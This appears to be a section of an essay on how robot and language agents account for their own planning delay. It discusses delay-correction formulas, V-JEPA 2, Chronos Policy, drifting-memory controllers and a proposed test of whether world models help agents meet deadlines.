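An agent with a perfect world model can still act too late if the model leaves out the time the agent spends planning. V-JEPA 2 predicts what happens to a cup when a robot arm moves, but it doesn't predict the 16 seconds of planning before the movement. On a faster computer, the same network would make the same predictions in less time. Planning time depends on the hardware, on how many plans the agent considers and, for a language model, on how many tokens it writes, none of which can be seen in an image of the table.

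An agent that knows its delay can correct for it. Let $\delta$ be the time it needs to decide, $a_0$ whatever it does in the meantime, and $g$ the goal. With a world model that accepts intervals, it first predicts the state at the moment its decision will be ready, and then chooses an action $a$, lasting $\Delta$, that suits that state:

$$\hat{s}_{t+\delta} = f(s_t, a_0, \delta), \qquad a^* = \arg\min_a\ \lVert f(\hat{s}_{t+\delta}, a, \Delta) - g \rVert$$

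A robot that lifts parcels from a conveyor belt moving at half a metre a second might need 1.2 seconds to decide and 0.8 seconds to reach the belt. The parcel moves a metre in that time, so the robot will miss by a metre if it aims at the parcel's position in its latest image. If it predicts the parcel's position two seconds ahead, it will aim at the right place. If it took 16 seconds to plan, as V-JEPA 2 does, the parcel would move more than eight metres before the hand arrived.

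The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of $\delta$. If deciding takes between 1.0 and 1.4 seconds, the robot's aim will be off by up to 10 centimetres. Planning is also circular, because a longer search finds a better plan but for a situation that is further in the future and harder to predict. The agent can avoid this circularity by fixing its thinking time in advance and planning for the moment when that time runs out. Recent agents may be better suited to this than to forecasting, since GPT-6 Astra was much better at keeping to requested durations than at predicting its own running time.

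Roboticists have started to build such corrections into training. *Chronos Policy* (2026), from a Stanford laboratory, describes a robot controller that takes as input when the camera captured each observation and when each action should take effect. This lets one controller handle slow sensors, late measurements and its own computing time. In simulation and on real robots, it performed better when the timing differed from its training, and as well as before when the timing was normal. The controller is punctual in the sense that it acts at the right moment, but it still works at a fixed rate and cannot yet speed up a whole task to meet a deadline.

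*Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*, in which the robot's memory drifts between observations, tested that idea on tasks where timing matters, such as matching the speed of a target that had already gone out of sight. The robots trained with an observation every 0.1 seconds and were then tested on other schedules. Robots with the drifting memory succeeded 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 62.1 percent for the best alternative, which also received the measured intervals but used them differently. With another type of controller, the gap was smaller, at 73.3 against 66.8 percent. Supplying the interval was evidently not enough by itself, and the experiments with timestamps in language models had the same result.

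World models can also reduce the delay by moving the thinking earlier. Dreamer 4 trains before the game starts and then acts without searching through plans. Assran and colleagues suggest the same remedy for V-JEPA 2's long pauses. An agent trained this way may keep up with events on tasks like those in Realtime-Bench without knowing how long it takes to think, as long as nothing happens that it hasn't trained for.

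### Would it help a language agent meet a deadline?

None of these experiments measured whether a world model makes a language agent better at judging durations or meeting deadlines. *V-JEPA 2* comes closest to language. It connected its encoder to a language model, and the combination scored 76.9 percent on TempCompass, a set of questions about events in short videos. But answering questions about a clip is different from estimating when one's own work will be finished. The robot results don't carry over easily either, because they concern movements that last seconds at most.

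The world a coding agent needs to model consists of test suites, downloads, other agents and people who take a while to answer. A useful model would predict both the result of a planned action, such as running the full tests, and how long it will take. Logs of past runs already contain the training data if the harness records durations.

Researchers could test the idea with AgentTime's methods. They would give two copies of the same agent the same clock and records, and give one of them the world model as well. They would also need a third copy that received only the average duration of similar past actions. If that copy met as many deadlines as the one with the world model, a simple table of averages would be the better tool.
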